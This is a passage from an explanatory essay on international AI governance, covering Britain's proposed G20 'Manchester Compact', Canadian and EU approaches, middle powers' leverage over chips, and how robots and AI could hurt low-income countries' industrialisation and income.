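Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would require AI that people can control, prompt disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. Britain is offering AISI's expertise to other countries and promises to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting.

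AISI gave Burnham a strong argument when it wrote, in a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. But President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait until the 2027 summit. Chatham House (2026) had concluded in March that the politics of AI made coordination close to impossible, and that governments should prepare proposals to put forward after a crisis.

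Canada's security planning has led it to a similar position. In March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, and a Canadian research institute brought together about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives to discuss five futures. *AI National Security Scenarios* presents international cooperation as the main response to all three futures with superintelligence, but Canada can't achieve that alone. The report therefore recommends that, if the leading powers won't cooperate yet, other governments draft the foundations of agreements for those powers to join later. Drafting requires few resources, and a prepared text could save months after an accident. It would achieve nothing if the accident were irreversible or the leading powers blamed each other.

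The EU has more immediate leverage because companies want to sell there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that EU requirements could affect how developers build frontier models, but only if officials specify them early enough. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe would probably accept an expensive audit to keep selling there, but it would be much less likely to abandon a race it expected to be worth far more than its European sales.

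Middle powers can influence how the leaders in AI test and release it more easily than whether they build it. A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could slow the leaders down by withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, but its members depend on the United States for defence and would have to act together, well before AGI arrived. Without such a coalition, most middle powers can only choose a supplier and try to negotiate better terms. Open models give them more bargaining power as long as those models remain close to the best closed ones.

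### What low-income countries could lose

Many countries have begun to industrialise by making clothes or simple electronics more cheaply than anyone else. Wages bring in foreign currency, and workers and managers learn skills that help them move on to more complex products. Capable robots could remove the reason to build factories in such countries.

Suppose the labour to sew a garment costs $10 in a rich country and $0.50 in a poor one, and shipping it from the poor country to the rich one adds $2. Production moves to the poor country because $2.50 is less than $10. If a robot in the rich country can do the sewing for $1.50, production moves back. The poor country can't respond by cutting wages, because shipping alone costs more than the robot.

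Call centres and data entry are at risk sooner, since AI can do that work without robots and nothing has to be shipped. Countries that lose this work would have to rely more on farming, minerals, tourism and services for their own citizens. Mineral exports may grow as the rest of the world builds more machines, but mines employ few people and often enrich whoever controls the state. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* reports that the United Nations technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, has warned of a "Second Great Divergence" like the one that separated rich countries from poor ones during the Industrial Revolution.

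Free AI models could bring large benefits to the least developed countries, such as medical advice where there are few doctors. But the Foundation for American Innovation notes that middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies to adapt, which the least developed countries often lack. A clinic also needs electricity, an internet connection and medicines to make much use of good advice.

Sharing the income would help more directly. If AI companies made $5 trillion a year in profit and gave 2% of it to the roughly 700 million people in low-income countries, each would receive about $140 a year. That would add substantially to incomes that average around $1,000 or less, though it wouldn't replace the growth that industry has brought elsewhere. The recipients couldn't enforce payment, since they control neither the companies nor anything the companies need. They would depend on a treaty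 among richer states, or on middle powers including a share for poorer countries in their own bargain.
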